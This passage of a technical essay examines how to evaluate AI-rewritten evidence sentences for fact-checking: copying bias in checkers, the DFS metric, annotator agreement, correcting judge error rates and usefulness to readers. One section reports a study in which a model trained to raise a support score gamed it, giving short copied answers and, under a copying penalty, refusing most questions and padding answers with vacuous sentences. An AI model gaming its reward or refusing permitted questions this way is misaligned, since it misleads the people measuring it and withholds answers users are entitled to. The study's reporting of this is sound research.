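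The checkers did worst on the systems that matter most for rewriting, which were highly faithful and copied relatively little. Among these, FactCC and DAE ranked only about 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. A checker that Durmus and colleagues then trained to avoid using density ranked 59.2% correctly. Current checkers may be less biased than these older ones, but a high average accuracy does not show that they are.

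Some researchers encourage copying. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* that, across six models, those that copied more tended to invent less. They used coverage and density as a proxy for faithfulness and trained models to prefer answers that reuse the source's wording. One of their tests, FaithEval, supplies text that conflicts with what a model is likely to have learned. After training on 365 examples, a version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method.

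This is good evidence that learning to copy can make a model rely on its source instead of its memory. The evidence that copying measures faithfulness is weaker, because Long and colleagues tested this partly with the checkers MiniCheck and AlignScore, and checkers usually accept copied text.

### Comparing systems at equal levels of copying

If copying alone can raise a score, a fair comparison must hold it constant. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, did this with Gigaword, a data set for writing headlines from the first sentence of news articles. They sorted the training examples into quarters by coverage and trained a separate copy of the same model on each quarter. The four models served as controls because they copied different amounts but had no special training for faithfulness. Three annotators judged each model's output for 200 articles.

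The table compares the controls with other systems. The last column estimates how faithful a control would be at the same coverage, by interpolating linearly between the four control results.

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Estimate for a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Control, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
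| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Baseline, trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

DAE training learns only from the words that the DAE checker labels factual, and loss truncation removes training examples that the model predicts especially poorly. Both methods were more faithful than the baseline, but they also copied more, and neither beat the estimate for a control at the same coverage. The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, generates a headline with each control and, among those that a checker accepts, keeps the one that copies least. It was about 2.5 points more faithful than the estimate for a control at its coverage, but less faithful than loss truncation in absolute terms. With only 200 articles, differences of a point or two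 are uncertain.

Headlines can be faithful without copying more of the article. Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to choose the best of the four control headlines for each article. Annotators had judged 98.0% of the chosen headlines faithful, and coverage was only 63.6%. Good paraphrases were usually available, but the difficulty was recognising them.

Dreyer and colleagues varied copying within a single model instead. As the model writes, their method multiplies the probability of an output by 2^(−|*f*|²/*h*²) for each copied fragment *f*. If *h* is 2, a two-word fragment halves the probability and a four-word fragment divides it by 16. Human annotators judged whether 600 outputs at each setting were factual, meaning consistent with the source. For a model trained on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, MINT rose from 9.7% to 70.8% across the settings, and the share of factual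 outputs fell from 94.8% to 76.7%.

They then used trend lines through the results to compare models at a MINT score of 50%. The CNN and *Daily Mail* model was factual 84.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a model trained on XSum, whose one-sentence summaries often contain details that the articles lack. Copying therefore explains only part of the difference between the two models.

Newer methods also need to be compared with systems that copy equally often. *BLooP* (2026) reports that its method, which increases copying, makes summaries more faithful without making them less readable. In a test on news articles, a Llama model used 4.0% of the human summaries' new words without the method and 2.0% with it. The trade may be worthwhile, but only a comparison at equal copying can show whether the method does more than increase copying. For rewritten evidence, an evaluator could group each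 system's rewrites by their overlap with the source and compare support within each group.

### How DFS combines preservation and copying

For a rewrite *p* and source sentence *s*, let *E*(*p*, *s*) be the entailment model's score for preservation and *O*(*p*, *s*) the overlap. DFS, the score that Sahitaj and colleagues propose, is the average over all pairs of:

*E*(*p*, *s*) × (1 − *O*(*p*, *s*))

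Sahitaj and colleagues argue that entailment alone is too easy to satisfy, since a rewriter can get a high score by changing a word or two or cutting off the end. Dividing the overlap by the length of the rewrite gives an excerpt an overlap of 1, so it scores zero, while a rewrite that adds context scores higher.

If the entailment model gives the good unemployment rewrite a probability of 0.95, the rewrite's DFS is 0.95 × (1 − 5/13), or about 0.58. A verbatim copy scores zero, as intended. The next table adds rewrites with errors and a second example. It uses the same entailment probability for every rewrite except the copy.

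| Source sentence | Rewrite | Shared words | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rate doubled in 2016." | "The rate doubled in 2016." | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| | "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics." | 5 of 13 | 0.58 |
| | "The homicide rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics." | 5 of 13 | 0.58 |
| "He took office in 2019." | "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office in 2019." | 4 of 6 | 0.32 |
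| | "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in 2019." | 4 of 10 | 0.57 |
| | "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019." | 4 of 11 | 0.60 |

The homicide version invents the subject and source of the figure, yet it scores the same as the good rewrite because it passes the preservation check and contains just as many new words. DFS therefore tests preservation and novelty but not support.

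Another problem, visible in the Zelenskyy examples, is that DFS rises with each added word. Adding "May" increases the score whether the month comes from the article or from the model's memory. If a rewrite keeps *n* words of the source sentence and has *N* words in total, its score is *E* × (1 − *n*/*N*), which approaches *E* as the rewrite gets longer. A model could copy the five-word unemployment sentence, append 35 invented words and still score about 0.83, because the copied part guarantees preservation. The score therefore conflicts with the minimality that Gunjal and Durrett recommend.

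### What the PrimeFacts scores imply

Sahitaj and colleagues calculated DFS for six models in mode B, where a model rewrites each linked sentence, and mode C, where it writes its own statements from the article. They estimated *E* with a version of DeBERTa-Large trained on pairs of short texts. Since DFS is the average of *E* minus the average of *E* × *O*, 1 − DFS/(average *E*) gives a rough estimate of the average overlap, with more weight on rewrites that have higher entailment scores.

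| Model | Mode B: *E* | Mode B: DFS | Mode B: implied overlap | Mode C: *E* | Mode C: DFS | Mode C: implied overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.06 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.65 | 0.06 | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.76 | 0.19 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 68% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.69 | 0.07 | 90% | 0.42 | 0.05 | 88% |
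| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 77% |

The unweighted average overlap may be lower, since near copies tend to have high entailment scores. It must lie between *E* − DFS and 1 − DFS, which is 88–97% for Qwen3-14B in mode B and 46–79% for Llama-3.3-70B. These ranges are broad but do not intersect, so the two models clearly rewrote to different degrees.

Entailment alone would rank Qwen3-14B first in mode B, although it barely changed most sentences. DFS ranks Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B first, and Sahitaj and colleagues' best argument for the score is that these models' rewrites also did well in search and fact-checking. A tendency for smaller models to copy more would fit with *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), which found that the conflict between staying faithful and writing naturally is sharper in smaller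 models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion parameters, changed the text about as little as Qwen3-32B did.

Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that DFS can underestimate quality when the source sentence already makes sense on its own. In that case the best output is an exact copy, which scores zero. Such sentences may be common, since nearly a third of Choi and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences already stood alone.

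Long sentences have a similar disadvantage, because they usually need only a small addition. Suppose a rewrite of a 25-word sentence replaces a pronoun with a two-word name and adds a two-word date. The result has 28 words, 24 of them from the original, so its DFS is only 0.14 even with an entailment score of 0.95. That is below Llama-3.3-70B's average of 0.21, although the rewrite needs no improvement. Differences in DFS between data sets may therefore reflect the length of their sentences.

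The penalty also covers only copying from the source sentence, so DFS counts phrases copied from other paragraphs as new. A good rewriter should often copy such phrases, because the missing context has to come from outside the source sentence, but this makes DFS a poor measure of how much of the rewrite is in the model's own words.

Different faults can produce the same DFS. Qwen3-32B in mode B and Llama-3.3-70B in mode C both score 0.09. Qwen3-32B preserved most of the content (*E* = 0.86) but changed little of the wording. Llama-3.3-70B's statements were much less likely to entail the sentences they cited (*E* = 0.39). A designer would need to encourage bolder rewriting in the first system and find out whether the second was dropping details or citing the wrong sentences.

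Scores based on general similarity also fail to separate omissions from false claims. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes FOF-80M, a text-comparison model meant to be sensitive to factual differences. The model gave a similarity of only 0.45 to a summary of a football story that experts had rated 5 out of 5 for consistency, because the summary left out some of the article's details. It gave 0.89 to another summary that combined real names from its article with false claims, which experts had rated 2 out of 5.

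### How trivial outputs exploit each measure

Scoring outputs that take no skill to produce is a simple way to find the weakness in a measure. The table does this for the sentence "The rate doubled in 2016."

| Output | Support | Preservation | New wording (1 − overlap) | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | Passes, as there is nothing to reject | Fails | Undefined | 0 |
| Full copy | Passes | Passes | 0 | 0 |
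| "Some rate changed." | Passes | Fails | 0.67 | Near 0 |
| Unrelated sentence | Fails | Fails | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Full copy plus 35 invented words | Fails | Passes | 0.88 | 0.83 |

An empty output has no words, so its overlap is 0/0. Software that records this as zero will score an empty output as perfectly original. If the software instead drops empty outputs from the average, a system can raise any of these scores, including DFS, by answering only the easy cases.

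Models learn such shortcuts when trained to maximise a score. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of supported sentences in its answers, first without and then with a penalty for copying. They call a sentence vacuous if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The table gives the results on ASQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

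| | Before training | Trained on support | Trained on support, with a copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Wording copied | 38.8% | 72.8% | 11.8% |
| Vacuous sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 67.4% |
| Questions refused | 6.1% | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 37 |
| Exact match with reference answers | 45.5% | 27.6% | 20.2% |

Training raised the support score but made the answers worse, both with and without the penalty for copying. Without the penalty, the model learned to give very short, mostly copied answers. The penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused most questions and filled many answers with empty statements.

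Even when errors are measured only in the sentences that a model writes itself, a low error rate is informative only alongside the amount of supported text. Averaged over five sets of questions, the copying penalty cut the error rate for such sentences from 4.7% to 0.9%. But the model then refused 79.7% of the questions, and the number of its own supported sentences per answer fell from 2.2 to 1.2.

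Prompts can have a milder version of this effect. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted made-up facts into text by the novelist Balzac and asked models about them, with or without an instruction to admit when the text did not contain the answer. For ChatGPT-5-mini, the instruction raised the faithfulness score, which measures how well a model avoids fabrication, from 74.1% to 89.8%, but correct answers about facts stated in the text fell from 96.4% to 90.3%, and from 89.0% to 72.0% with the longest inputs. The faithfulness score alone would not have shown this drop. The drop was smaller for DeepSeek-v3.2, whose correct answers fell by less than a point while its faithfulness rose from 86.7% to 91.2%.

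### Reporting support, preservation and overlap separately

Changing the formula can fix some of DFS's faults. DFS drops to zero for a faithful copy, as would a formula like the F1 score. Dreyer and colleagues consider this undesirable, so they use a weighted average, (2*F* + *A*)/3, where *F* is factuality and *A* is the MINT score.

An average has its own drawback because new wording can offset errors. When Dreyer and colleagues made the CNN and *Daily Mail* model copy less, its combined score rose from 66.5 to 74.7, even though the share of factual outputs fell by 18 points. That might be acceptable in research on summarization, but rewritten evidence is not better if it has four times as many errors.

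*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) proposes ParaScore, which adds a reward for different wording to a score for similar meaning. The reward stops growing once the difference in wording reaches a set limit, 0.35 in the study. A similar limit in DFS would remove the incentive to keep adding words. DFS would still not detect an invented month, because neither half of it checks the additions against the article.

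It is safer to report the three properties separately and make support a condition for using the rewrite at all:

1. *Support:* Reject a rewrite if any part of it fails the support test, and report the share that passes.
2. *Preservation:* Report the scores of the rewrites that pass. Review the low ones, because the rewrite may have lost an important condition or only an unimportant detail.
3. *Overlap:* Report this for the same rewrites, without setting a target. High overlap is a reason to check whether the source sentence already stood alone or the model failed to add the context it needed.
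4. *Missing output:* Report how many sentences produced no rewrite, together with the average length of the rest.

Under these rules, the homicide version fails at the first step, no matter how new its wording is. A verbatim copy passes with an overlap of 1, and someone can then decide whether it needs more context. "Some rate changed" passes on support, but its preservation score is low because it keeps so little of the original.

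Most of these figures should be easy to produce for PrimeFacts, because Sahitaj and colleagues already have the articles, the rewrites, and the separate preservation and overlap values for each pair. Only support is missing, and they could estimate it by testing each rewrite against its whole article. They would then know how many of the new words that raise Llama-3.3-70B's DFS come from the article.

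## Checking the automatic scores against human judgement

Overlap is a simple count, but the scores for support and preservation come from checker models that make mistakes. To find out how often, an evaluator has people label a sample of rewrites and compares their labels with those from these models. The same labels can also help correct the error rate that a checker reports and choose its threshold.

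### What annotators see and answer

Annotators need the text that the rewriter had, which for PrimeFacts means the whole article. But someone who has just read about unemployment will find "The rate doubled in 2016" perfectly clear, so the questions should come in this order:

1. *Standing alone:* With only the rewrite on screen, is it clear who and what it is about?
2. *Support:* With the article open, does it support everything in the rewrite? If not, which words lack support?
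3. *Preservation:* Does the rewrite leave out anything important from the original sentence?

A single scale can mix up lack of support with omission. On the five-point support scale that Yeginbergen and colleagues used for FullCite, a 3 means that the quotation supports only part of the claim, and a 4 means that the claim leaves out part of the quotation.

Annotators should mark the unsupported words because a verdict on a whole sentence may miss a small error. Zhang and colleagues found an averaging bias in verdicts on whole summaries, and it also occurs within sentences. On two further data sets, human labels for sentences matched the average verdict on the smaller claims in each sentence better than they matched the strictest verdict.

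The annotators' instructions also need a rule about outside knowledge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 summary sentences. One document said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary follows from the document only if the reader knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences needed such outside knowledge, and annotators had to link to a reliable page that supplied it. In rewritten evidence, these additions are still inventions, but a separate label prevents annotators from disagreeing about how to classify them.

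An "unsure" option is also useful for finding claims that may need clearer instructions or a third opinion. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of tracing unsupported claims, agreement was lower on claims that at least one annotator had found uncertain.

Finally, annotators should not see the checker's verdict. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgements of whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. The judgements matched on 56% of 6,742 items when people worked from scratch, and on 72% of 4,165 items when people saw GPT-4o's label first. Some annotators probably deferred to the model, though the two sets of items covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap.

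### Which rewrites to label

A random sample may consist mostly of near copies, and the RAGTruth figures showed that these contain far fewer errors than sentences in a system's own words. Labelling a larger share of the heavily reworded items therefore makes sense, as long as the final estimate corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose a system produces 800 near copies and 200 heavily reworded sentences. Annotators label 100 of each and find 2 errors among the near copies and 12 among the reworded sentences. The error rate in the labelled sample is 14 out of 200, or 7%, but weighting each group by its share of the output gives an estimate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4% for the whole system.

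### Agreement in the PrimeFacts study

Sahitaj and colleagues had two annotators with a background in fact-checking label 100 rewrites from mode B and 100 from mode C. Qwen3-235B, which the researchers considered the strongest model overall, produced all 200, each from a different article. The annotators rated how well each statement stood alone, from 1 (incomplete) to 3 (complete), and chose its type of evidence, such as a quotation or a statistic.

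For standing alone in mode B, the observed agreement was 0.87, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.255. Alpha is 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if the same labels were paired at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When nearly all the labels are the same, random pairs seldom disagree, so a few observed disagreements lower alpha sharply.

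The table shows this with two invented sets of 100 rewrites, simplified to two labels.

| | Nearly all complete | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say "complete" | 84 | 44 |
| Both say "incomplete" | 3 | 43 |
| They disagree | 13 | 13 |
| Observed agreement | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Alpha | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The "nearly all complete" column is close to the PrimeFacts figures. In that column, at least one annotator faulted 16 rewrites, but the annotators agreed on only 3 of them. If the real labels were similar, the study is good evidence that most of the rewrites stand alone, but weak evidence that the annotators could identify the ones that don't. In mode C, agreement was slightly lower (0.835) but alpha was higher (0.474), presumably because the labels varied more.

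*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports almost no agreement (alpha = 0.01) among three annotators who rated the faithfulness of 100 answers, with an average rating of 4.78 out of 5. Their averaged ratings still correlated at 0.59 with a model's ratings, so they were not just noise.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which stays high when one label dominates and would be about 0.84 for the "nearly all complete" column. But a poor checker can still score well on AC1. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for building and testing RAG systems, compares its automatic checker with two annotators on the faithfulness of 175 statements. Average agreement was 93.1% and AC1 was 0.926, yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha, was −0.01. The checker did no better than chance at picking out the statements the annotators had rejected. Any single statistic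 can mislead here, so a study should publish the counts themselves.

### What no errors in 100 can show

Sahitaj and colleagues found no factual inconsistencies in either sample. If a share *p* of all rewrites contained one, the probability of seeing none in 100 would be (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. Across the 49,718 linked sentences in PrimeFacts, that would be nearly 1,500 faulty rewrites. To rule out a rate above 1%, annotators would have to check about 300 rewrites and find no errors.

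The calculation also assumes that the annotators would notice every inconsistency. If they noticed only 70%, the limit would rise to about 4.2%. They may have missed some because they were asked to score whether a rewrite stood alone and what type of evidence it gave, not whether the source supported it. A rewrite with an invented month would get full marks for standing alone. The study reports no agreement figure for support, and it did not examine rewrites from the other five models.

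### How closely model judges match people

In their clinical study of quotations, Zhang and colleagues checked their judge's ratings of support on 70 claims with quotations. The judge had rated 30 fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing these ratings.

| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 91.4% | 0.853 |
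| Annotator 1 and the judge | 91.4% | 0.858 |
| Annotator 2 and the judge | 88.6% | 0.810 |

The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Outside annotators might agree less, because these two helped design the study.

Whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge was stricter. Of the 30 claims the judge rated partly supported, one annotator considered 4 fully supported and the other 5. If 4 in 30 of each model's partly supported claims were in fact fully supported, the share of fully supported claims would rise from 37.1% to about 45% for claude-opus-5, and from 75.6% to about 79% for gpt-5.4. These corrections are rough, but they suggest that the judge's strictness explains only a small part of the gap between the two models.

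Changing the judge can matter more, so scores from different judges are not comparable. Across all the models, the original judge had a kappa of 0.788 with gpt-5-mini and 0.647 with grok-4.3, which the researchers call substantial agreement. Yet for gemini-3.8-flash, the original judge rated 73.5% of quoted claims fully supported, while gpt-5-mini rated 67.6% fully supported and grok-4.3 rated 53.6%.

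For FullCite, two of the authors and GPT-5.4 each rated 50 citations. The two people disagreed with each other and with the model most often over adjacent scores, such as 1 and 2. Yeginbergen and colleagues therefore also counted scores within one point as agreement, and for later analysis merged the five scores into no, partial and full support. Merging 1 and 2 loses little, since neither means that the quotation clearly supports the claim. But the sample was small, and all 50 citations came from one model and one citation method.

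Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a more lenient judge than people. People working from scratch rated 35% of the items unsupported, while GPT-4o rated only 18% of the same items unsupported. To investigate the disagreements, an independent person reassessed 537 items. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original human judges (kappa 0.07). Both values are low, so one person's label should not be treated as the truth. When a person and an automatic checker disagree, someone else should look at the source again.

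### Correcting a measured error rate

If a checker flags 10% of rewrites, the true share of bad ones is probably not 10%, because the checker misses some and flags some good ones. Let *f* be the share it flags, *s* the share of bad rewrites it catches, *a* the share of good rewrites it wrongly flags, and *r* the true share of bad ones. Then:

*f* = *s* × *r* + *a* × (1 − *r*), so *r* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

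If the checker flags 10% of all rewrites, catching 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones, the actual share of bad rewrites is *r* = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 7.7%. Out of 1,000 rewrites, about 77 would be bad. The checker would catch 54 of them, miss 23 and wrongly flag 46 good ones.

These error rates are realistic. GPT-5 caught 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences in Ding and colleagues' data, excluding sentences that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge. Its balanced accuracy of 82.5% implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful ones. With those rates, the corrected figure would be 6.2% instead of 7.7%, so small changes in the false-alarm rate matter.

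Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and show how to calculate its uncertainty. If *n* is the number of rewrites the checker scores, and people have labelled *m*<sub>b</sub> bad and *m*<sub>g</sub> good ones to estimate its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>b</sub> + (1 − *r*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*<sub>g</sub>] / (*s* − *a*)²

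With 1,000 scored rewrites and labels for 100 bad and 100 good ones, the 7.7% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6.8 percentage points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Labelling 30 bad and 170 good rewrites instead would reduce it to about 5.8 points.

However, if people labelled 200 random rewrites and ignored the checker, the margin of error would be only 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected checker beats human labels alone only when it is accurate enough, and that it must be more accurate when errors are rare. At a true rate of 7.7%, a checker that is equally good at recognising good and bad rewrites would need to be correct about 94% of the time, even with an unlimited number of rewrites to score. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough for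 that task, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Reusing calibration labels across many batches saves labelling work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad rewrites changes, provided that the checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The calibration set can therefore contain extra bad rewrites.

The two rates may change with the rewriting model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers from two models and measured the judges' quality by *s* − *a*, known as Youden's *J*. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler also found a case in which using one set of calibration labels for both models led to the wrong model being ranked as better, with apparently high confidence.

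A checker that tends to flag unfamiliar wording could cause the same problem with rewrites. Suppose it wrongly flags 8% of good rewrites from a model that paraphrases heavily, instead of 5%. If it flags 10% of that model's output, the true error rate is about 3.2%, not the 7.7% that the 5% figure would give. The evaluator therefore needs separate labels for each rewriting model. When *J* is close to zero, the formula divides by a very small number and the result is unreliable, so the evaluator needs a better checker or more human labels.

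### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The evaluator can use the labelled sample to measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds, then choose the one with the lowest total cost:

cost of a miss × number of misses + cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms

The table applies this to 1,000 rewrites, 77 of them bad, at three invented thresholds. A false alarm costs 1 unit.

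| Threshold | Bad ones caught | Good ones flagged | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 39 | 9 | **48** | 204 | 789 |
| Medium | 70% | 5% | 23 | 46 | 69 | **161** | 506 |
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 8 | 185 | 193 | 225 | **345** |

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged rewrite. A strict threshold makes sense if the system can replace the rewrite with a verbatim copy, because a false alarm then does little harm. If a person must review it, a false alarm matters more because it takes up their time. The choice also depends on how common bad rewrites are, so the counts must reflect the system's real output, not a sample with extra errors. A threshold usually looks slightly better than it is on the labels used to choose it, so the evaluator should test it on labels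 kept aside.

A system can also use two thresholds, accepting rewrites with high scores, rejecting those with low scores and sending the rest to a person. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that this could save considerable work. They gave GPT-5 access to the web pages that annotators had consulted and kept only the sentences that it rated explicitly supported. The kept sentences made up more than 60% of the total, and fewer than 4% of them were unfaithful.

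## Measuring usefulness to readers, search and fact-checking

A rewrite can pass every check that its source supports it and still be of little use. Its usefulness depends on who or what will use it. A person needs evidence that is easy to understand and quick to check. A search index, the store of text that a search program looks through, needs wording that will match later queries. A reader model needs enough context to reach the right verdict.

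The sentence "The rate doubled in 2016" is not very useful for readers, search or fact-checking outside its article. Adding a link to the article could be enough for a reader, but not for a keyword search.

### What rewriting gives people, and what it costs them

The most detailed evidence about human readers comes from the study in which Worledge and colleagues defined the five kinds of output, from extractive to abstractive. In it, 31 paid annotators judged answers to 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining several facts, and health questions.

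Seven systems answered the questions. The extractive system returned source snippets. For the quoted system, GPT-4 built an answer from quotations. GPT-4 then rewrote that answer for the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive systems, so all four used the same evidence. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources and Google's Vertex tool searched for citations afterwards. The seventh was Google Gemini, whose answers were collected in August and September 2024. All these models are more than two years old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

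Annotators first rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 3, with the citations hidden. They were then timed as they judged whether each sentence's citations fully supported it. Perceived usefulness was as much as 200% higher for the GPT-4 and Vertex system than for the snippets, but the share of properly cited sentences was less than half as large. Sentences from that system also took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. The 200% figure probably refers to a rescaled score, since an average on a scale from 1 to 3 could rise that much only by going from 1 to 3.

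The table gives figures for each system. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts of citation failures.

| System | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported | Sentences partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 236 | – | – | – |
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90.3% | 2.5% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 88.7% | 6.6% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85.2% | 9.9% |
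| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4 and Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 43.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 16.8% | 8.9% |

(The study's own text puts Gemini slightly lower, at 15.0%.)

Rewriting explains only a small part of the overall fall in support. The share of fully supported sentences drops by about five percentage points from quoted to entailed answers. The large drop occurs in the two systems outside the shared set, and most of their failures are sentences with no citation. Finding citations after writing the answer seems to reduce support far more than rewording quotations chosen beforehand.

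However, rewriting changes the kind of failure. When a quoted sentence lacked full support, it usually had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, two-thirds of the failures were sentences whose citations supported only part of what they said, which a reader can notice only by opening the sources. Such sentences were about four times as common in entailed answers as in quoted ones.

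Paraphrased sentences also took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, although they were meant to convey the same information. The increase persisted when the researchers looked only at fully supported sentences. Readers checking an exact quotation only have to make sure that it is not out of context, while those checking a paraphrase must also compare its meaning with the source. Entailed answers were little more than half as long as quoted ones, yet a whole entailed answer took about as long or longer to check.

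### When people benefit from new wording

The researchers examined the quoted answers that received less than the top rating for usefulness and found that the problems varied by type of question. Of these answers, 72% of the explanations for third-graders had an unsuitable style. One quoted answer about the Episcopal Church used the words "bicameral" and "synodical", whereas the paraphrase described "a big meeting called the General Convention". On questions that required several facts, 53% of the lower-rated answers gave the facts without the conclusion. On health questions, 80% were too long.

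Paraphrasing can fix only the first of these faults, because by definition it keeps all the information and draws no conclusions. Accordingly, it made the third-grade explanations more useful but left the ratings for multi-fact and health questions about the same. Entailed answers were rated more useful than quoted ones for all four kinds of question. Of the quoted answers rated below the top, 65% had a paraphrased version that got the top rating, and 90% had an entailed version that did. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because answers selected for low ratings tend to score higher when rated again, even if they are unchanged.

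An addition can be both useful and risky. For example, a user asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, and the quoted answer said that "she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy", without saying who "she" was. The abstractive version named Elaine Stritch. That is correct and supported by the retrieved pages, but the model that wrote this version was given only the question and the quoted answer, so it must have supplied the name from memory. The annotators' usefulness ratings could not have shown whether the name came from memory or from the source.

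Worledge and colleagues conclude that no single kind of output suits every use:

| Setting | Recommended output | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, and the source's wording is suitable | Extractive or quoted | Finding legal documents, reading patient histories |
| Low stakes, and the information needs reworking | Abstractive | Brainstorming, creative writing |
| High stakes, and the information needs reworking | Paraphrased or entailed | Turning a consultation into clinical notes, simplifying medical records |

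The last setting is the hardest, and the researchers say experts still need to check the output. Fact-checking evidence often falls into this setting because errors matter and many sentences need added context. A system could index the standalone rewrite for search and show readers the original sentence beside it, so they can check the wording quickly.

### Perceived usefulness and correct decisions

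The annotators' ratings measure how useful an answer seems. Annotators were told to reward concise answers, which favours entailed output, and they often lacked the knowledge to tell whether an answer was correct. The study did not test whether citations helped people catch false statements.

A format can speed up checking while readers still miss many errors. *HoT* (2025) tested a format that highlights the facts an answer takes from the question. 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, and highlighting cut the time they needed by nearly 25%. They recognized 84% of the correct answers as correct but only 55% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is hardly better than chance.

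*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on evidence in machine-written text, describes a user study in which people trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them. This makes partly supported sentences more concerning, because the citation may reassure readers who never open it.

Many readers won't have time to open the cited source. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers, of whom 88% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations and 47% said that checking took substantial mental effort. Peer reviewers are expected to read carefully, so the general public probably checks citations even less.

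The order of evidence can matter as well as its wording. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a ranked list of sentences, which people could stop reading once they had seen enough, with a model-selected set of sentences. People verified 94% of claims successfully with the ranking, compared with 74% with the selection, and read an average of 2.5 sentences instead of 3.9. The study is a good example for testing rewrites because it measured both the accuracy of people's decisions and their effort.

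### Whether a search can find the evidence

The PrimeFacts study is the fullest comparison of copied and rewritten evidence for search and verdicts. Sahitaj and colleagues built separate indexes for copied sentences (mode A), standalone rewrites (mode B) and free extraction (mode C). They used the claim checked in each article as a query, and counted a result as relevant if it came from that article.

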